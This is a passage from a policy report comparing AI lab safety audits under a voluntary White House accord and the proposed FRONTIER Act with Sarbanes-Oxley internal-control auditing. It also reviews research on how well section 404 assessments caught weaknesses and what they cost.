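| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack systems in unintended ways | Management's duty to maintain ICFR | No approval required before a run or release |
| Internal team | Check that the controls operate as intended and that staff fix any problems | Management's assessment under section 404(a) | No published conclusion |
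| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls operate as intended | Attestation under section 404(b) | No auditing standard and no published opinion |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes problems | Audit committee under section 301 | No stated power to appoint or dismiss the auditor |

The accord is voluntary. National Law Review noted that it imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

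AS 2201 distinguishes preventive controls, which stop errors from happening, from detective controls, which find them afterwards, and says that effective systems often combine the two. The accord's first layer mainly describes monitoring, which is a detective control. This gap matters particularly for approvals, because a company could keep its promise about monitoring without anyone having the authority to refuse a training run.

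The external assessor has to determine only whether controls are "operating as intended". Auditors would call this a test of operation without a test of design. If a lab intends its monitors to read 1% of an agent's actions, and they do, the control operates as intended. Whether 1% is enough is a question about design, which a company could leave out of the assessor's contract.

The accord still gives safety staff a public promise to cite when management resists an outside review. In MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, Bill Wright of the data storage company Everpure compared the structure with existing ways of managing financial and cybersecurity risk. He added that auditors would need to see which data trained a model, how the model changed and what it did after deployment. A lab that kept proper change records would already have much of this information.

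### Who counts as independent

Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the signatories have neither a common auditor nor a single method of testing. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion piece in Fortune, the head of an assessment firm objected that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An evaluator might have helped design the controls under review, or might accept a scope too narrow to cover the main risks.

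Desai's firm sells AI assurance, so it would gain from rules that favour accredited assessors. But the National Law Review lists the same omissions, and the history of financial auditing supports the objection. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. An auditor in that position risks losing the larger fee if it gives an unwelcome opinion.

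The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an audit firm from keeping its client's books, designing its financial systems or performing its internal audit. The lead partner must leave the engagement after five years. A firm also may not audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit as the firm's employee within the previous year. Companies still pay their own auditors, though the audit committee chooses the firm.

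Similar prohibitions would be harder to apply to AI, because few people understand frontier models well and many of those people move between labs and the organisations that scrutinise them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment on California's AI law, lists one writer who has since joined Anthropic and one adviser who has joined OpenAI. Neither move suggests anything improper, but a two-year ban on assessors taking lab jobs would exclude many qualified people or require much higher pay.

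### Laws and bills

California law relies mainly on disclosure. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors, but they do not have to commission an audit. Ziosi and her co-authors call this approach "trust but verify" because companies design their own practices and government bodies can check their claims. They want California to strengthen its capacity for assessment. The law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois (SB 315).

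Two other Californian bills, as introduced in 2025, addressed the assessors themselves. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection could attract labs without compelling them, but it would also give each lab a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

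The most detailed audit plan is in a federal bill, Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The text dated 22 July would create two kinds of review. The amounts in the table cover the previous 36 months.

| | Compliance audit | Licensed assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |
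| Main question | Has the developer followed its own safety framework? | Are the framework and the safeguards adequate? |
| Who performs it | A competent third party | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which sends the government a redacted copy | The government and the developer at the same time |

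The developer would publish a redacted version of each report within 30 days. The compliance auditor and the developer would be barred from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. Both reviews would cover more than released models, since the compliance audit would include a detailed assessment of internal controls and the licensed assessment would cover risks from internal use.

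Obernolte's bill fills the gap that the accord leaves between operation and design, at least for the largest developers. It also uses accounting terms, requiring a licensed organisation to report any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness". The bill's list of definitions omits all three terms, so assessors would have to decide for themselves how to distinguish them.

The bill is much more lenient than securities law towards assessors who do poor work. Investors can sue a financial auditor who misled them. Under the bill, people harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed organisation only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. The main penalty would be losing the licence, which the government would have to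 revoke if models the organisation had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. An organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored, which gives assessors a strong reason to report faults in writing.

Even if the bill became law as early as January 2027, the first compliance audits would not be due until about a year later. The largest developers' first licensed assessments might not begin until the second half of 2028, because the government would have six months to write the licensing rules, and the developers would have a year after it licensed the first assessor with capacity to take on the work.

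### Levels of assurance

A financial audit aims for reasonable assurance, a single level of confidence that is high but not absolute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes four AI Assurance Levels, because the evidence available to an assessor varies so much between engagements.

Brundage and Dreksler's group recommends AAL-1, which it equates with the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. At this level, assessors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. At AAL-2, the group's near-term goal for the leading developers, assessors have more access to confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out material deception by the company.

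An audit of approvals would probably need at least AAL-2. An assessor who tests only the model that a lab supplies cannot tell whether the lab trained another one without approval. To check that the list of training runs is complete, the assessor needs records of how the lab allocates its computing power, which Brundage and colleagues include among the material auditors should see. No financial auditor claims to rule out deception, because people can collude and management can override controls, so AAL-4 would be a higher standard than public companies meet.

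The proposal also differs from financial practice in its timing. An annual opinion on a model could become misleading within days, so each finding would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically if one of them stopped being true. The FRONTIER Act has a weaker version of this rule, which gives a licensed organisation seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid.

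*Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for a body like the PCAOB to oversee auditors, and for payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Some of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain from a larger market for audits. But the contributors admit that the two highest levels are out of reach, which makes the proposal more credible because people only trying to sell audits would have little reason to say so.

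### Internal audit at a lab

Unlike outside auditors, an internal audit team works at the company all year. It tests controls that other departments run, and it should report to the board's audit committee so that managers cannot suppress its findings. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Alphabet and Meta trade, does not.

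Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI argued in 2023 that frontier AI developers need an internal audit function too. In his view, it could find risk practices that do not work, give the board information that does not come through management, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He acknowledged that internal auditors might miss problems and would create costs and friction.

The accord's second layer resembles this function, but its wording doesn't specify whom the team reports to. If the team reports to the executive in charge of training, it will face the same difficulty Cynthia Cooper did at WorldCom, without her route to the audit committee. The team is also supposed to ensure that staff fix the problems it finds. An auditor who designs a repair later has to judge her own work, so the team should confirm repairs and leave their design to others.

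An internal team has a large advantage for frontier runs because it can attend an approval meeting and see whether anyone asks a difficult question, while an outside auditor who arrives in January has only the minutes. Outside auditors can save time by using the work of competent and objective internal auditors, but under AS 2201 they should rely on it less as the risk associated with the control increases. This suggests that a lab's outside auditors could accept the internal team's tests of Tier 2 changes but should re-perform the Tier 4 approvals themselves.

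Few people today could audit these controls well. Internal auditors know how to test whether a control worked, and model evaluators know what a dangerous capability looks like. Desai argues that assessments need both kinds of expertise and that neither alone qualifies a person to judge the whole system. A team could pair an internal auditor with a model evaluator on every review.

### What the auditor would measure against

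Accountants audit against settled criteria. Under SEC rules, the framework a company uses must come from a body that followed due process, including wide distribution for public comment. COSO's framework meets that requirement for financial controls. No equivalent framework exists for the safety of frontier models.

A lab's own framework is the obvious substitute, and the FRONTIER Act would use it for compliance audits. The result would then depend on how much the lab had promised, so a lab with hardly any rules would pass, while one that broke its strict rules twice would have two deviations to explain.

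The bill's licensed assessments treat any developer's safeguards for a model as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. An assessor who expects AI to cure cancer could accept almost any danger, while a more sceptical one could reject the same model on the same evidence. Accounting rules also leave room for judgement, but they rarely allow two careful auditors to reach opposite conclusions about the same accounts.

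Other documents supply parts of a standard. COSO's guidance on generative AI (2026) set minimum expectations for eight types of use, such as posting entries or making judgements. It can help an auditor decide whether a company controls its use of AI, but not whether a frontier model is safe enough to train. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) described ten voluntary practices for training and evaluating AI agents, which three US agencies published on 16 October. They include assessing risks in a structured way before each training run, and starting or resuming the run only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied with the assessment. An auditor can check that the assessment took place, but the word "satisfied" sets no standard for judging whether the leaders should have been.

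A lab's auditor could begin with the criteria that are already precise. Did every job above the compute limit have an approved record before it started? Did the version that ran match the hash on the approval? Did anyone continue past a hold point with a result outside the forecast range, and if so, who agreed? Two competent auditors with the same logs should give the same answers. The auditor could issue a formal opinion on these questions and a separate commentary on whether the lab's limits were strict enough. The commentary would include the assessors' reasons and any disagreement among them. Separating the opinion from the commentary would stop a lab from presenting good record-keeping as proof that its models are safe.

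Someone would still have to write the criteria. Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. Privately written standards can still be acceptable, since COSO's own sponsors are five private associations of accountants and finance professionals. But COSO published a draft of its framework and invited anyone to object before companies adopted it, and the accord includes no public review of this kind.

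## What two decades of Sarbanes-Oxley show about effect and cost

Precise criteria and independent auditors are worth paying for only if they lead to better results. Most large listed companies have published assessments of their controls since late 2004, and researchers have compared those assessments with what later happened to the accounts. They have found some benefit, but also that the assessments missed many weaknesses. They have found very little evidence about change management.

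### IT weaknesses and unreliable figures

In 2009, Bonnie Klamm and Marcia Weidenmier Watson published an early study of 490 companies that had reported material weaknesses under section 404, according to North Dakota State University, where Klamm taught. Companies whose weaknesses involved IT had more misstated accounts than companies with only other kinds. Because every company in the sample had reported a weakness, the study cannot show how much worse these companies were than healthy ones.

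*The Consequences of Information Technology Control Weaknesses on Management Information Systems* (Li, Peters and colleagues, 2010) looked at profit forecasts instead. Managers base forecasts partly on figures from the systems that produce the accounts, so bad systems should lead to bad forecasts. The sample was 3,025 annual observations of companies from 2004 to 2006, including 40 with a reported IT weakness and 277 with only other reported weaknesses. The average forecast missed actual earnings by 0.9% of the share price at companies with effective controls, 1.6% at those with other weaknesses and 4.1% at those with IT weaknesses. After the researchers adjusted for size, losses, volatility and other differences, an IT weakness was still associated with 2.5 percentage points of additional error, about six times the figure for other kinds of weakness.

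The effect was smaller in a larger sample. A later version of the study, as reported by the magazine CFO, covered 2004 to 2008 and found an average error of 3.6% with IT weaknesses and 1.2% with none. More than half of that gap remained after adjustment, and the error linked to IT weaknesses was three times the error linked to other kinds of weakness.

Companies with IT weaknesses were unusual in other ways. In the 2010 paper, 38% of them were losing money, compared with 8% of companies with effective controls, and only 55% used one of the four largest audit firms, compared with 93%. A badly run company may have both poor software controls and poor forecasts without one causing the other. Li and colleagues partly addressed this problem by following companies from one year to the next. Forecast errors rose by 3.1 points more at companies that newly reported an IT weakness than at those that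 had none in either year. Errors fell by only 0.7 points at companies that had fixed a weakness, just short of statistical significance. But a company whose IT controls get worse may also be getting worse in other ways that year.

*IT Does Matter*, a later paper on the same subject, linked IT weaknesses to more subsequent restatements (corrections of published accounts), higher audit fees and a greater chance of executives losing their positions. IT weaknesses also took longer to fix than other weaknesses.

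None of this measures the effect of change management separately. Li and colleagues placed it in a wider category, data processing integrity, which had the strongest link to forecast errors but also included failures to recognise risks. *IT-Related Material Weaknesses In Internal Control* (Hermanson, Ivancevich and Ivancevich, 2007) sorted 254 IT weaknesses at 109 companies and found that 72 mainly concerned access, 32 change management and 15 segregation of duties. Even if each of the 32 was at a different company, only 29% of the companies had a change management weakness. At that rate, about a dozen of the 40 cases in the forecasting study would have involved change management, too few to study separately.

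### Companies near the size threshold

Comparing companies just above and just below a legal threshold gives better evidence about cause and effect. A company with $74 million of publicly held shares is much like one with $76 million, but for years only the larger one had to comply with section 404.

Peter Iliev used this threshold in a 2010 paper in the *Journal of Finance*. He found that compliance led small companies to report earnings more conservatively, one of the Act's aims, but also imposed substantial costs and on balance reduced their market value. His estimate measures investors' gains and losses at small companies in the first years, when auditors followed a more demanding standard than today's. It excludes any benefit to other companies from greater trust in the market.

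Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay took a less favourable view of exemptions in 2017. They estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but that weaknesses they failed to disclose and fix reduced their earnings by $719 million. The $719 million estimate depends on a model of which companies had undisclosed weaknesses, since nobody could observe them.

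Restatement rates don't clearly favour either side. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) gives the SEC's figures for material restatements of accounts from 2014 to 2016:

| Type of company | Auditor attests to controls | Average share restating each year |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly held shares of $700 million or more | Yes | 1.5% |
| $75 million to $700 million | Yes | 2.7% |
| Under $75 million | No | 2.5% |
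| Emerging growth companies | No | 4.0% |

The two middle groups restated at almost the same rate, although only one of them had audited controls. Attestation may prevent few errors, or auditors who examine controls may find more past errors, which would raise the number of restatements even as the accounts improve. GAO's own sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023 is also inconclusive. Of the 56 exempt companies, 73% cited both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59% of the 44 others, but in samples this small the gap could easily be due to chance.

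Thresholds also change behaviour. Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu found in 2024 that companies cluster around the size limits at which regulations begin to apply, apparently to avoid the cost. A lab's teams could respond to a limit on training compute in the same way, which is another reason to check jobs just below the limit.

### Warnings that never came

An assessment of controls is most useful if it warns of trouble before the accounts turn out to be wrong. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, examined how often this happened at companies that later restated their accounts and had identifiable control weaknesses at the time of the misstatement. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness during the misstatement period. The rest had reported that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The proportion that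 reported a weakness fell over time.

The finding shows that when controls failed badly enough to produce wrong accounts, investors usually had no warning. Section 404 may still catch more than a third of all weaknesses, because the sample leaves out companies that found a weakness early, corrected it and so had nothing to restate.

Companies were less likely to report their weaknesses if they were large, needed outside capital or paid their auditor more for other work. They were more likely to report them if they had recently changed managers or auditors, or if the auditor had put in more effort. Frontier labs are large and need a great deal of capital, so on this evidence they belong to the group least likely to report their weaknesses.

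Later research found a similar rate. GAO describes a 2023 study by Camélia Radu and Aline Segalin Zanella of 53 companies that restated and 53 that did not. Auditors had given adverse opinions on controls at 34% of the companies that restated, during the misstatement or the year before, and at about 6% of those that did not. If 2.5% of all companies will restate, these rates imply that the chance is about 13% for a company with an adverse opinion and about 1.8% for one with a favourable opinion. An adverse opinion is therefore a useful warning, but a favourable one adds little to what investors already knew. These figures are rough because the sample is small.

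Fraud is no easier to foresee. In a study of 127 fraud cases that GAO cites, auditors had reported material weaknesses beforehand in 36, or 28%. By contrast, GAO cites a report by the Center for Audit Quality, an association of audit firms, which found that 97% of reports on controls issued within a year after a company announced a material restatement disclosed at least one material weakness. Much of what companies disclose about their controls therefore confirms a failure that investors already know about.

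Penalties may be part of the reason. Rice and Weber, with Biyu Wu, studied 659 companies that announced restatements between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to Global Compliance News' *Study Disclosing Internal Control Weaknesses May Backfire* (2015), 134 of them had reported material weaknesses beforehand. Those companies were more likely to face penalties than those that had reported none, perhaps because their managers could not plausibly claim later to have been unaware of the problem. The American Accounting Association quoted the researchers as calling for stricter enforcement against false reports, though they conceded that this would be difficult because judging controls involves so much discretion.

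Audits are another weak point. PCAOB staff reported that in 39% of the audits they reviewed in their 2024 inspections, the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts, the controls or both. The rate was down from 46% a year earlier. At the four largest US firms, it fell from 26% to 20%. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even when an auditor gathered too little evidence, the accounts may still have been right.

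### Fewer reported weaknesses

Reported weaknesses became much rarer in the first years. CFO calculated these figures for companies with at least $75 million of publicly held shares:

| Fiscal year | Companies with any material weakness | Companies with an IT weakness | IT share of companies with weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 15.8% | 3.6% (102 companies) | About 23% |
| 2008 | 5.8% | 1.5% (66 companies) | 25.2% |
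| 2009 | 3.3% | Under 1% (41 companies) | 29.1% |

One accountant told CFO that the fall in reported weaknesses showed Sarbanes-Oxley was working. Companies repaired many controls in those years, but in 2007 the PCAOB also replaced its first standard for audits of internal control with one that required fewer procedures, and reports of IT weaknesses dropped mainly among clients of the largest audit firms. Rice and Weber also found that companies with real weaknesses were reporting them less often, and warned that fewer disclosures might not mean better controls. The number of disclosures depends on how many weaknesses exist and how many of them people find and admit, and the two can move in opposite directions.

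KPMG, citing data through 2022, noted that IT had become the most common issue in auditors' adverse opinions for the first time. Companies filing for the first time also accounted for a growing share of adverse assessments, with the highest rates in 2021 and 2022 since the Act's early years. KPMG suggested that a rush of new listings had left companies too little time to prepare. Outside auditors therefore seem to have the most to find at newly listed companies, yet under the SEC's 2026 proposal, described earlier, Anthropic and SpaceX would have about five years without an attestation.

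### What compliance costs

Nobody knows exactly what section 404 costs, because auditors charge a single fee for examining both the accounts and the controls. GAO summarises the most detailed breakdown, which comes from a survey of 1,454 respondents covering roughly fiscal years 2007 and 2008. The average company spent $676,000 on audit fees for section 404, $434,000 on its own staff, $208,000 on consultants and $83,000 on other expenses, about $1.4 million in all.

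To estimate the cost of attestation alone, GAO examined 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change and then levelled off. After adjusting for revenue, GAO found that companies without an exemption paid 19% more in audit fees. The sample was random but too small to represent all companies. A study of earlier transitions, from 2004 to 2007, found that fees rose by more than 50%.

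People disagree about whether costs are still rising. One audit committee member told GAO that the hours auditors spent testing controls had grown from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and that fees had risen from about $900,000 to $3 million. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007. Both may be right, because inspectors can lead auditors to ask for more documentation even when the standard stays the same.

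Compliance costs small companies the most relative to their size. In 2006, GAO found that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at companies worth more than $1 billion, according to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from attestation. In 2012 it exempted emerging growth companies for as long as they keep that status, which is at most five years. In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with revenue under $100 million and publicly held shares worth less than $700 million. All of these companies must still assess their own controls.

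Each widening of the exemption has met the objection that it weakens investor protection. In 2011, SEC staff studied companies with $75 million to $250 million of publicly held shares and found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of protection, as Claims Journal (2011) reported. Pressure to loosen the Act returned in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have moved the PCAOB's work to the SEC, although the final law left that out. At a hearing in June, the subcommittee's chair, Ann Wagner, asked whether the Act's "most burdensome provisions are still serving investors", according to Ho, in *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*. The hearing record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025), includes a draft bill to make the SEC revise its size thresholds. The SEC issued its own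 proposal in May 2026.

For a frontier lab, these sums are negligible. The $1.4 million that the average company in the survey spent in a year would pay for about seven hours of idle chips in the $576 million training run described earlier. Approvals burden a lab mainly through delay, which research on audit fees does not measure.

### The same problems outside accounting

These failures might be limited to accountants, who depend on clients' fees and judge figures that leave room for interpretation. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, makes it possible to check this because it compares US security rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the electricity grid, defence contractors, health records, cloud services and payment cards.

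Self-assessment also proved unreliable in other fields. In the early years of the federal rules on health records, the health department relied mainly on organisations' own assessments, and when it began to audit a sample, it found widespread violations. The Defense Department let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked multifactor authentication and other required protections. It now requires many of them to be assessed independently.

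Outside checks had faults too. Some of the scanning tools that verify security under the payment card rules missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The health department's investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, and at one point numbered 60, while complaints and data breaches increased. Experts also told Mitch and colleagues that detailed rules can encourage organisations to meet each requirement without thinking about security more broadly.

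Two cases closely resemble problems at AI labs. An industry body ran voluntary reliability standards for the electricity grid for years, but some companies did not fully follow them, and in 2005 Congress gave the body the power to impose penalties. The White House accord is still at the voluntary stage. In the federal programme for approving cloud services, delays led some agencies to use unapproved services. Researchers who wait too long for an approval may likewise bypass it.

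The comparison provides strong evidence that organisations overstate their own compliance and that independent checks reveal this. It provides much less evidence on whether compliance prevents harm. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which regimes produced the best security, because there is little public data on how well the regulated organisations are protected.

### What a lab can infer

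Nobody could repeat this research on AI labs. Suppose a lab without proper approvals has a 5% chance of a serious accident each year, and approvals halve it. Researchers would need about 900 years of observations from labs with approvals, and as many from labs without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With six labs, collecting that much data would take 300 years. A few years without an accident are therefore no evidence that a lab's approvals work, and one accident would be weak evidence that they don't.

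Labs also lack anything like a restatement. Rice and Weber could count missed weaknesses only because companies later had to correct their accounts in public. If a lab wrongly approves a model with a concealed fault that never causes visible harm, the approval will continue to look sound. As a partial substitute, whenever its evaluators develop a better test, a lab could run it on stored versions of models it approved earlier and publish a correction wherever the new result would have changed the decision. Auditors could then check whether the original approval record contained a warning that somebody ignored. This would still miss any fault that the newer tests cannot find.

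The studies of warnings matter even more at a lab, where some harm is irreversible. The lab's board should therefore treat an adverse report on controls as grounds to stop. A favourable report should not lead it to relax other safeguards, such as isolating training environments.

The research on penalties suggests milder consequences for a team that reports a gap in its controls before anyone else finds it than for one that hides the same gap. If a lab or regulator punishes only the teams that admit a weakness, teams will learn to describe their controls as effective. Auditors should also look for hidden gaps often enough that teams expect to do worse by hiding one than by reporting it.

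Uncertain benefits can still justify the expense. An approval system that costs $100 million a year, mostly in delay, pays for itself if it reduces the annual chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points. No study could detect an effect that small. But the same calculation would justify almost any safety measure, even a useless one, if the accident is bad enough, so the lab still needs evidence that its own controls catch faults. It can get some within months, without waiting for an accident, by submitting requests with planted faults and having outsiders repeat past approvals.
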